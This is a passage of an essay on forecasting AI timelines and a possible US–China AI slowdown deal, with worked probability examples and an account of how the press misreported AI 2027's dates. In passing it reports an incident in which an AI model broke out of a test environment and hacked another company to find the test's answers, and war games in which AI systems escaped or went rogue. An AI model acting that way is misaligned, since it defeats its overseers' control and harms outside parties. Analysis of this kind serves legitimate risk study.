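The planner can learn something even before then. The figures above imply a 24% chance of a joint text. If forecasters with good records say 50%, the planner should raise the estimate for the deal to about 15%, halfway between 5% and 25%. The method is attractive because it uses the opinions of people with a track record to make an estimate about a year for which nobody has a track record.

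A single question rarely provides much evidence, so the questions in a cluster should cover different things. Suppose a second question, such as whether the US Congress will fund research on monitoring chips, is as informative as the first and its answer has a separate cause. Two positive answers would then raise the chance of a deal from 10% to 50%. Asking whether ministers will pose for photographs with the joint text would add nothing, because a planner who knows about the text can already guess the answer. Counting it as separate evidence would make the planner far too confident.

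The method's weakest part is the planner's 60% and 20%, which are opinions about how the distant future connects to the near one, and nobody can score them until 2029 has passed. A supporter of the deal could choose questions that will probably have positive answers anyway, such as whether diplomats will meet to discuss AI, and then treat each meeting as a sign of progress. Tetlock's tournaments support the forecasters' short-range answers but are much weaker evidence that a cluster identifies the right future. A fast AI takeoff might also be over before some of the questions close.

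### Chains, exact stories and classes of futures

A planner can estimate a scenario's chances by multiplying the chances of its steps, as with the earlier eight-step path to a policy's success. Five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, have a 33% chance of all happening. Small errors in the estimates for each step can change the result a lot. If each step is actually 70% likely, the chance of all five happening is 17%, about half the original estimate.

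Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic by ignoring how earlier steps change the probability of later ones. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a president offers China a deal and a 15% chance that the US trains enough inspectors to enforce one. Multiplying the two gives about 2%. But a president who had made the offer would be very likely to train the inspectors. If that probability is perhaps 90%, the chance of both is 13.5%. Almost any future can look impossible if someone divides it into enough steps and treats them as independent.

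Even a careful chain covers only the main events, and a published scenario has hundreds of details. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) states that its goal was predictive accuracy, and that being concrete meant "depicting one of many possible futures". On episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, co-author Eli Lifland said that they tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as when AI would take off and how far governments would get involved, and then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they chose the hypothesis that seemed best to them about what goals the AI systems would end up with, and Lifland recalled giving it a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Three such details, each with a 15% chance given the ones before it, would leave a story with about a 0.3% chance before anyone considered the rest of it.

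Choosing the most likely event at every step also produces an unusual story. Lifland gave the example of a world where something extremely strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who goes month by month will always leave it out, but over three years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. The writer's calm future is therefore less likely than not, even though the choice for each month was right. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few strange events, but also saw that critics would criticize any particular one.

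For these reasons a probability should belong to a class of futures with stated boundaries, and the story should serve as an example of the class. The easiest way to draw boundaries is to ask yes-or-no questions with dates. Two questions about the deal give four classes, and each possible future falls into exactly one of them:

| | Superintelligence before 2035 | No superintelligence before 2035 | Total |
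|---|---|---|---|
| Deal signed by the end of 2029 | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| No deal signed by then | 63% | 27% | 90% |
| Total | 66% | 34% | 100% |

The figures are illustrative and use the earlier example of a 70% chance that a deal would hold off superintelligence until 2035. Because the classes don't overlap and leave nothing out, their probabilities must add up to 100%. A deal signed in 2031 belongs in the second row, which might surprise someone who had read only the scenarios' labels and not their dates.

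The table limits how much probability a planner can give a good story. A detailed account of a deal that works is one of many futures in the 7% class, so it cannot be more than 7% likely. If the planner writes another story about a deal that works, the two have to share that 7%. Tetlock's experts worked without such a limit, and their probabilities for separate branches added up to far more than 100%. Dividing every figure by the total would have brought the sum to 100%, but it would also have given too much weight to whichever outcome they had split into the most branches.

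A planner can also use the table to find gaps in a set of scenarios. In this table, futures with neither a deal nor superintelligence have a total probability of 27%, so a set with no scenario for them has a large gap.

### The most likely year and the median year

For the date of an event, the classes are years. Many such forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the AI Futures Project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a lower standard than superintelligence. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 11% in 2029. The remaining 49% covers later years, none above 10%, and the possibility that AGI never arrives. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability reaches 51%.

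Now suppose progress is a little disappointing, and the forecaster moves two percentage points from 2027 to the years after 2029. The mode is still 2027, now at 18%, but the total probability through 2029 drops to 49%, so the median moves into 2030. A reporter who compares the old mode with the new median will write that the forecast has slipped by three years, even though the forecaster has barely changed their mind.

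The mode also depends on how the years are grouped. If the forecaster groups the original years in pairs, 2026–27 has 25% and 2028–29 has 26%, so the most likely period no longer includes the most likely year. The median doesn't depend on the grouping in this way, so it is better for comparing forecasts over time. But like the mode, it doesn't show the spread, so two people with a median of 2030 might disagree about whether AGI could arrive next year.

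### Which year *AI 2027* depicted, and for whom

When Kokotajlo and Lifland began the project in early 2024, Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 for AGI, meaning he thought it had an even chance of arriving by the year in the scenario. Lifland's median was 2038. The dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post that traces both men's forecasts back several years.

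Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had moved closer together by the time the scenario came out on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo's had moved later, to 2028, in February, mainly because of work by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic on what AI systems still lacked after doing well on benchmarks. Lifland's had moved earlier, to 2031. According to AXRP, everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or nearly so. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, notes that hardly anyone associated with the project seemed to expect events to move as fast as they did in the story.

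The authors considered setting the story a year later but decided against it because the change would have required a lot of rewriting without altering the lessons they drew. Lifland told AXRP that the computing figures were easy to adjust after the story was written, but that changing the date or speed of the takeoff was a lot of work. The group says it would have rewritten the story if its modelling had made 2027 look implausible.

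That was a defensible choice for an exploratory scenario, in which the exact year matters little. *AI 2027* was meant as a forecast, though, and its year was the most memorable thing in it. Its first footnote, as quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, did tell readers that the authors' median dates were somewhat later and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". It did not give the medians, so readers had to look for them in a separate forecast, which gave Lifland's and Jurkovic's dates but not Kokotajlo's.

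The authors tried to avoid seeming overconfident about the ending but took no similar precaution with the year. They considered the race ending more likely than the slowdown, and Lifland said they wrote both partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem surer of it than they were.

### How newspapers reported a long delay

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new computer model of AI progress, along with later forecast dates. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and had set 2034 as the date for superintelligence. The Irish Examiner also ran the report, under the title *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The report mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of them had expected a later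 date, but it still compared that most likely year with a different kind of figure.

It also confused Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's. Kokotajlo's own median for autonomous coding that January was late 2029, while the early 2030s matched Lifland's median of early 2032. The AI Futures Project's website displayed the model's results with Lifland's settings by default, and the group says the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all presented those results as Kokotajlo's view. The site labelled them as Lifland's, but the group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

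The displayed results showed what the model produced when every input was set to its median, which can be very different from the median of the model's results. Suppose the wait for an automated programmer is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 10 years, and the further wait for AGI is also equally likely to be 1, 2 or 10 years, whatever the length of the first. Each wait has a median of 2 years, so setting both inputs to their medians puts AGI 4 years away. But the nine equally likely combinations add up to 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years, so the median total is 11 years.

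This happens because one long wait is enough to delay the whole sequence. The same effect explains why, in early 2026, Lifland's median dates for an automated coder and for AGI were about three years apart, even though Lifland's median estimate of the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

The forecasts changed much less than the headlines suggested when medians are compared with medians and modes with modes. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by between two and three years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. The mode, or most likely year, moved even less. Lifland told AXRP, in figures from early 2026, that it was now around 2028 or 2029, and that Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

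The error kept appearing after it had been corrected. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, also from January, called 2027 a "central estimate", which most people would take to mean something like a median. In October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. But 2027 was a mode at publication, and 2034 was the date the Guardian had reported for superintelligence. Voss therefore reported a seven-year delay when the actual change was under three years, and by October Kokotajlo had long since moved his dates earlier again.

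### The title

Some critics blame the title. One complained that it gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term attention and made the authors look like prophets. Others thought the whole presentation was more confident than the authors were. Newspapers can hardly be expected to treat 2027 as one possibility among many when the year is in the project's name.

Members of the team replied that they had been open to other names and would probably have chosen one if that critic had complained before the launch. They had held a survey, and Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the published title. Another participant objected that this title would have misdescribed the story, which had only about seven paragraphs on what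 superintelligence is like.

Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that the name had contributed to people's focus on the date, which he said was stronger than the team had expected. He also thought many readers had moved in the right direction by taking seriously the idea that powerful AI could arrive soon. That is probably true, and a vaguer title might have reached fewer of them. But the name led some readers to believe that the authors expected AGI in 2027, when nearly all of them did not. In a reply to another critic, the team conceded that it should have made its uncertainty clearer or taken the time to move the story to a later date.

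On 22 November 2025, the authors added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. The addition came more than seven months after publication and did not prevent January's headlines. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently, so a reporter who wanted two comparable numbers would have had to search for them.

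### The authors' dates up to November 2026

The medians for AGI have moved in both directions since work on the scenario began:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The move to later dates in January 2026 looks modest beside earlier changes. Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 implied a median of roughly 2070, and by the end of 2022 his median was 2027. Lifland's was about 2060 in 2021. The January 2026 change is a small part of this record and doesn't show that the forecasters had given up on fast progress.

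The figures in the last row follow from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved the median forecasts for AGI earlier by about a year and a half. For an automated coder, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Much of this came from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every 4. He also lowered the length an automated coder would need to reach, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. Dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves a little over six months at the new pace. So a good part of the change came from his judgement about the target,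 which no measurement could have settled.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their probabilities of AGI arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so the median for those above 50% is now no later than the end of 2027.

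Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. From this they calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. On this measure, events were five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

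They then used several methods to estimate dates from this. Most were simple extrapolations of recent trends, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also took the thousands of possible futures their model had generated and kept only those in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Half of these had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, that date moved later, because a more gradual rise before November suggests a more gradual one afterwards.

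Discarding the futures that conflict with the evidence is a way of applying Bayes' rule, and it is right if the model is sound. But when a model gave less than a 4% chance to what happened, the model may be wrong, and the few futures that remain are unusual for that model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss where the model might have failed. The extrapolations are more reassuring because they don't depend on the model's rare cases and most of them still point to 2027.

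The estimate behind the revision is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 times, with the same share due to AI, AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. The case would be stronger if the acceleration were 3 times.

The revision also makes it easy to repeat January's mistake in reverse. The 2034 date in the January headlines was for superintelligence, while the 2027 date in the November update is for a superhuman AI researcher. A reporter who compared the two could wrongly write that the group had moved its forecast seven years earlier. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about the end of 2028 in August, so it has moved earlier by at least one year but less than two.

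## Estimating whether the favoured policy will be adopted

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now think likely, governments have about a year to agree on a slowdown before AI research gets much faster. Whether they will agree is a separate forecasting question, and the quality of the proposed policy does little to answer it. Kokotajlo, quoted by Mowshowitz, has defended recommending "what would actually be good" to an audience that probably won't listen. An official deciding how far to rely on a US–China deal needs a numerical estimate of the probability that the two governments will agree to one.

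### Defining adoption

The probability of adoption depends on what counts as adoption. It could mean just a signed agreement to slow down AI, all of Plan A, including open research, or something in between. A forecaster who gives an inspected slowdown a 10% chance has to give Plan A a lower chance, because Plan A is an inspected slowdown with further conditions.

Whether a treaty has entered into force may be the wrong test of whether the policy has been adopted. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects hundreds of officials on each side to be in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War, rather than the two countries signing a big treaty and leaving it at that. If that happened, a forecaster using the treaty test would count the policy as not adopted even though it was working. The forecaster would make the opposite error if both sides signed a treaty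 and then ignored it.

Defining adoption by what the governments do is safer. One version would be "By 31 December 2029, the US and China have each halted all AI training runs above a published size for at least 90 days, and each has let the other's inspectors into its largest data centres." The 90-day minimum rules out a brief, symbolic pause. The deadline matters because a deal would be of little use to its supporters once somebody has built superintelligence.

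### The outside view

In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman belonged to a team in Israel that took eight years to write a school textbook on decision-making. When he asked each member how long a finished draft would take, the answers ranged from about 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and he couldn't think of one that had finished in under seven years. His own estimate a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

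Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called the team's first approach the inside view, in which people forecast a project from its own details. The outside view, the usual remedy for the planning fallacy, starts from what happened to similar projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned it into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of similar past projects, records how they turned out, and only then asks whether the new one differs enough to justify a different figure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in 2002 that rail projects cost on average about 45% more than planned. In 2004, planners applied the method to a proposed Edinburgh tram line, which its promoters had budgeted at £320 million. Earlier projects suggested that the city needed about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

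Flyvbjerg could use completed railways because he was estimating what a railway would cost once built. A forecaster estimating whether governments will adopt a policy mostly needs examples of proposals that failed, which are harder to find. Historians write books about treaties that changed the world, but a proposal that never got past a committee may be recorded only in the minutes.

### How long three treaties took

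| Treaty | Early proposal | Entry into force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests except underground | April 1954, when India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing | October 1963 | 9½ years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles | November 1981, when Ronald Reagan offered to give up such missiles if the Soviet Union did | June 1988 | 6½ years |
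| Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | 1983, when Nordic countries proposed international controls | January 1989 | between 5 and 6 years |

The end of 2029 is about three and a half years after Plan A was published, so a US–China deal by then would be faster than any of these treaties. But the comparison depends heavily on the starting point. John F. Kennedy announced new test ban talks in June 1963, and the treaty was in force four months later. A supporter of an AI deal can accurately cite those four months, while an opponent can cite the nine and a half years counted from an earlier starting point.

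The starting point for AI is just as debatable. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, and governments to step in if the companies refused. The period from that letter to the end of 2029 is almost seven years, about as long as the two faster treaties took.

The table can't be used to estimate the chance of a deal, because all three proposals in it succeeded. It shows roughly how long adoption takes when it happens. Other proposals have failed. In 1946, the US proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Countries began signing a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but the US Senate voted it down in 1999, and it has never entered into force. A forecaster who looked only at the table would miss these failures and conclude that such proposals are always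 adopted eventually.

### The dispute over comparable cases

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that many questions about AI risk have no clear reference class of similar cases, and that forecasters cannot count how many civilisations have survived the arrival of transformative AI. This is a strong objection to a base rate for human survival, but a weaker one to a base rate for policy adoption, because governments have often considered limiting dangerous technologies, even if none was quite like AI.

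Nuclear arms control is the most common comparison. Kokotajlo accepts part of it, because in both cases the leading power holds itself back to get a deal. But he told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons endanger their owners far less than AI does. A warhead is very unlikely to turn on the country that built it, and a president can't easily use one to become a dictator at home. If he is right, the US has more reason to restrain itself over AI than it had over nuclear weapons, and a forecast based on the nuclear record would be too pessimistic.

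Other differences make the nuclear record too optimistic. Limits on AI would cost some of the world's largest companies a great deal of money, whereas nobody profited from selling the public the use of missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but for AI limits they would also have to establish what a data centre's chips are doing.

The Montreal Protocol is a better guide to the role of companies. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, publicly supported international limits, which removed an important obstacle. But DuPont could hope to sell substitutes, while an AI company that gives up on superintelligence has no obvious substitute to sell.

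Kokotajlo prefers the example of the wartime alliance between the US and the Soviet Union. The two were close to being enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and by November the US had formally included the Soviets in its military aid programme. The example shows that rivals can change course within months after a shock. But it is flawed as a reference class, because Kokotajlo picked a single case, and one where cooperation happened. A fair class would include other dangers shared by rival powers, such as Covid-19, which threatened both the US and China in 2020 while relations between them got worse. The allies of 1941 also faced an enemy that neither of them controlled, whereas much of the danger from AI would come from systems that each country was building to get ahead of the other.

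Kokotajlo says that in about four of roughly 100 war games run by the AI Futures Project, the countries agreed to shut down AI progress and rebuild it slowly and openly. More often, players turned towards a shutdown only after an AI had escaped or gone rogue, when it was usually too late. These results don't justify forecasting a 4% chance of such an agreement. The players had no voters, donors or generals to answer to, and most of the games began a few months before AI automated AI research, so they left out the years in which governments might have acted earlier or used up their goodwill.

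When it is disputed which reference class to use, a forecaster can choose several and write down the reason for each before looking up how often its cases succeeded. Choosing afterwards would let the forecaster get almost any starting rate. If three defensible classes give 5%, 12% and 25%, that range is a more honest starting point than the figure the forecaster likes best.

### A starting rate and an update

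In an invented example, a forecaster finds 20 past proposals in which one great power asked another to accept inspected limits on a new technology, and the powers adopted 2 of them within four years. The four-year window should match the period in the forecasting question. Counted from 1954, the test ban is a failure under this rule, because the treaty came into force more than four years later.

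Two out of 20 is 10%. With so few cases, forecasters often use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

P(adoption) = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = 3 / 22 ≈ 14%

Laplace's rule of succession keeps a forecaster from giving a 0% chance to something merely because it hasn't happened yet. With no successes in 20 cases, it gives 1/22, or about 5%.

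The forecaster then adjusts the estimate for current evidence. Suppose that both governments have just set up offices to prepare for inspections, and that the forecaster thinks this is twice as likely if a deal is coming as if one isn't. The odds of adoption were 3 to 19, so they are now 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6/25, or 24%.

The choice of cases can affect the estimate as much as the evidence does. If a supporter argues that ten of the failures are too old to be relevant, the starting rate becomes 3/12, or 25%, before anyone considers the evidence. If an opponent finds 20 more failures, the starting rate becomes 3/42, or about 7%, and the same evidence raises the estimate only to 13%.

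As with the question clusters, forecasters should not double the odds again for each piece of news with the same cause. For example, a protest letter, a Senate hearing and a bill might all follow one AI accident.

### Asking an opponent

Someone who opposes the policy should make the same estimate, using the same definition and deadline but choosing their own cases. Opponents are biased too, but the aim is to find where the two sides disagree, which is easier if each splits the estimate into steps.

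| | US makes a serious offer | China accepts, given an offer | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Opponent | 5% | 40% | 2% |

In this invented example, the supporter thinks a deal is nine times as likely as the opponent does. They nearly agree about the Chinese government, and most of the gap comes from their views of the US government. They could argue at length about Chinese strategy without getting much closer, but evidence about the president's intentions might settle most of their disagreement.

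Supporters and sceptics of Plan A may not disagree much about whether it will be adopted. Semafor compared the plan to "a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, but the authors also think it will probably not happen. "Fairy tale" could mean a 1% chance or a 10% chance, and without a number nobody can tell how much the two sides disagree.

Kokotajlo is also less confident about China than the plan's story suggests. He thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. They probably won't want a deal until at least one of these views changes, which he expects to happen. He thinks the US is less likely than China to end up wanting a deal, though he doesn't hold this view strongly, because the country in the lead will be more inclined to think that things are going fine. Chip smuggling could also prevent a deal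 that both governments wanted. If China doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove to the US that it has no secret project.

### The authors' odds and Kokotajlo's revision

Plan A is one of several courses that its authors considered. Hamamoto gives the odds that five of them put on each:

| Plan | What happens | Authors' odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to an inspected slowdown with open research | 3–15% |
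| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects and uses the time for safety work | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company slows itself down a little | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% |

An indefinite shutdown comes under "other". All five authors think Plan D the most likely, including Larsen, who gives it 50%.

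Imagining an outcome in detail tends to make people overestimate its probability. The authors spent about a year imagining Plan A this way and still think it improbable, which is reassuring. But their highest estimate is five times their lowest, although they worked on the same document with much the same evidence. Any single figure for Plan A is therefore very rough.

80,000 Hours reports a higher range, 5–20%, for Plan A "or something like it". That looser wording could explain the difference, since a deal without open research might count as something like Plan A. Neither range has a reported deadline, so both are hard to score.

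On the Lawfare podcast, recorded on 3 August 2026, host Kevin Frazier said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures. Frazier linked the change to an incident at OpenAI, in which an AI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers. Kokotajlo had already described the incident to 80,000 Hours as a real case of people losing control of an AI system.

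The increase for Plan A says less than it seems to. Kokotajlo took ten points away from Plan D, and they had to go somewhere. If he had simply shared them among all the other possibilities in proportion to their earlier chances, Plan A would have risen to

15% × (80 / 70) ≈ 17%

That accounts for about two of the three points. The incident seems to have persuaded him that an unrestrained race was less likely, but it barely changed his view of whether a deal with China would replace it.

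### Events from July to December 2026

Much of what has happened since then points more clearly to some kind of AI regulation than to a deal with China. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the letter, and he found this very encouraging. The letter is better evidence than a petition from campaigners would be, because many of the signatories stand to lose money if AI slows down. But they asked for the means to slow AI development, which a government could acquire and never use.

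Members of Congress introduced bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lieu citing the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the bill. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, and many people panicked. Around the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on superintelligence. The weekly news roundup *AI #185* commented that it was suddenly "not so crazy" to think such a ban might pass.

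That may be right, but only a few percent of bills introduced in Congress become law. A bill with support from both parties and millions of worried voters has a better chance than most, but may still be more likely to fail than to pass. Both bills are also domestic, so they affect the chances of a deal with China only if Kokotajlo is right that China will take American proposals more seriously once the US has made real sacrifices itself.

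Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Hamamoto, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised within hours to match one of its proposals, on outside evaluators, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. In a second part in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

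Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, had asked the government to slow the industry down. His proposal looks much more like Plan C+ than Plan A. The AI Futures Project defines Plan C+ as a slowdown of at least two months through domestic regulation. A forecaster updating on Amodei's essays should therefore raise the probability of Plan C+ a good deal and that of Plan A only slightly. The essays could even make Plan A less likely, if politicians pass the milder law and feel that they have dealt with the problem.

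The talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are more directly relevant. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement mentioned that agreement.

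These meetings make a deal somewhat more likely, because officials who already talk to each other can move faster after a shock. But they are weak evidence that an inspected slowdown will happen. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, yet the two countries kept competing to build more powerful AI. Leaders can promise human control without giving up any chips. Similarly, Semafor noted that China's top diplomat said in June that the country was speeding up its plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, but China could lead such an organisation without slowing its own companies.

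On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. This is evidence against a deal while Trump is president, because a binding slowdown with foreign inspectors in American data centres would be very robust regulation. The strength of that evidence is less clear because his position has shifted. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, but in early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the US far behind China.

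Kokotajlo draws hope from reversals like these. He told 80,000 Hours that the administration had gone from condemning the idea of licensing AI to using export controls to stop Anthropic from deploying a model. He thinks people in Washington are good at judging what is politically possible now but bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. That is a fair reason not to put the chance of a deal near zero. But the administration can also reverse a new policy quickly. It let Anthropic restore the models within three weeks, and a slowdown has to last much longer than that.

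Trump's term ends in January 2029, and in *AI 2040* it is the next president who makes the deal. His views would matter less if there were time to wait for a successor. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a deal before the handover, a 50% chance that the new president arrives with no deal in place and AI takeoff not yet under way, and a 12% chance that this president then reaches a deal during 2029. If a takeoff rules out a deal, the total is

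2% + (0.5 × 12%) = 8%

If, again for illustration, the chance of reaching 2029 without a takeoff is only 25%, the total falls to 5%. So the shorter timelines that the AI Futures Project published in November should lower its estimate for Plan A, unless faster progress frightens governments into acting sooner.

A probability of about 3% to 10% for an inspected slowdown by the end of 2029 seems easier to defend than Kokotajlo's 18%, though his figure may cover a longer period. Most of the successful treaties took longer than the time available, two summits have produced no written limit on AI development, and the most influential proposals in Washington are for something milder. The most plausible reason for a higher estimate is an accident much worse than the Hugging Face hack. Even after such an accident, the war games suggest that governments might agree only once they could no longer enforce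 a deal.

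## Forecasting what follows if the policy is adopted

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlso whether people will learn to make superintelligence safe if they have enough time. He said "Yes, probably", provided they carry out Plan A really well, but added that, all things considered, people would not solve the problem in time. These answers are consistent because the first is a forecast of what follows if governments adopt the plan, while the second allows for the likelihood that they won't.

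### The risk under Plan A and the overall risk

Kokotajlo also cited a chance of roughly 15% of total catastrophe even under Plan A, and compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. That figure covers only the futures in which governments adopt the plan. To get the overall risk, a forecaster needs the law of total probability, which splits the future into cases that don't overlap and leave nothing out, then weights the risk in each case by how likely the case is:

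P(catastrophe) = P(plan) × P(catastrophe | plan) + P(no plan) × P(catastrophe | no plan)

Suppose governments have a 10% chance of adopting the plan, the top of the range that seemed easiest to defend for an inspected slowdown by 2029, and that the risk without it is 60%. The 60% is illustrative. Kokotajlo said only that, under current conditions, AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. The overall risk is then

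0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.015 + 0.54 = 55.5%

Someone who assumes the policy will be adopted will report a risk of 15%, about a quarter of the real overall figure. Even if the chance of adoption is 20%, the top of the paper's range, the overall risk is still 51%.

The same formula shows why an unlikely plan can be worth pursuing. If campaigners raise the chance of adoption from 10% to 15%, and the plan really causes the difference between the two risks, the overall risk falls by

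0.05 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 2.25 percentage points

That is a large reduction when the catastrophe might kill everyone, and it fits the AI Futures Project's description of Plan A as "plausible enough to aim for". Making the plan itself completely safe, with its chance of adoption still at 10%, would lower the overall risk by only 1.5 percentage points. Safety work that cut the risk if there is no deal from 60% to 57.5% would lower the overall risk as much as the campaign would.

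The 60% is an average over very different futures, so the effect of Plan A also depends on which of them it replaces. Suppose that half of the futures without Plan A are a race at nearly full speed, with a 70% risk, and the other half contain some milder slowdown, with a 50% risk. Moving five points of probability from the race to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by 2.75 points, but moving five from the milder slowdown would reduce it by only 1.75. A campaign for Plan A could even increase the overall risk. If it moved five points from the milder slowdown to Plan A, but politicians also gave up on domestic rules and another ten points moved from the milder slowdown to the race, the first shift would lower the risk by 1.75 points and the second would raise it by 2.

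Some deals are also worse than the average one. Campaigners may win their extra five points by accepting a weaker deal, with fewer inspections or less open research, and that deal would probably carry a risk well above 15%.

### Observing a treaty and bringing one about

Governments may sign a treaty because something has frightened them, in which case the treaty is evidence of danger as well as a protection against it. In the following invented example, the world is either alarming or calm, and a treaty halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases.

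| | Alarming world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this world | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that governments sign a treaty | 50% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a treaty | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | 40% | 10% |

Governments sign a treaty in 18.5% of all futures, made up of 15 points from the alarming world and 3.5 from the calm one. The risks that an observer would find are

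P(catastrophe | treaty) = (0.15 × 0.4 + 0.035 × 0.1) / 0.185 ≈ 34%

P(catastrophe | no treaty) = (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.665 × 0.2) / 0.815 ≈ 31%

So the treaty looks slightly harmful, although it halves the risk wherever governments sign it. The reason is that 81% of the futures with a treaty are alarming ones, compared with 18% of the futures without. An official deciding whether to bring about a treaty needs a different comparison, in which the mix of worlds stays the same. Statisticians write this with the word "do":

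P(catastrophe | do(treaty)) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%

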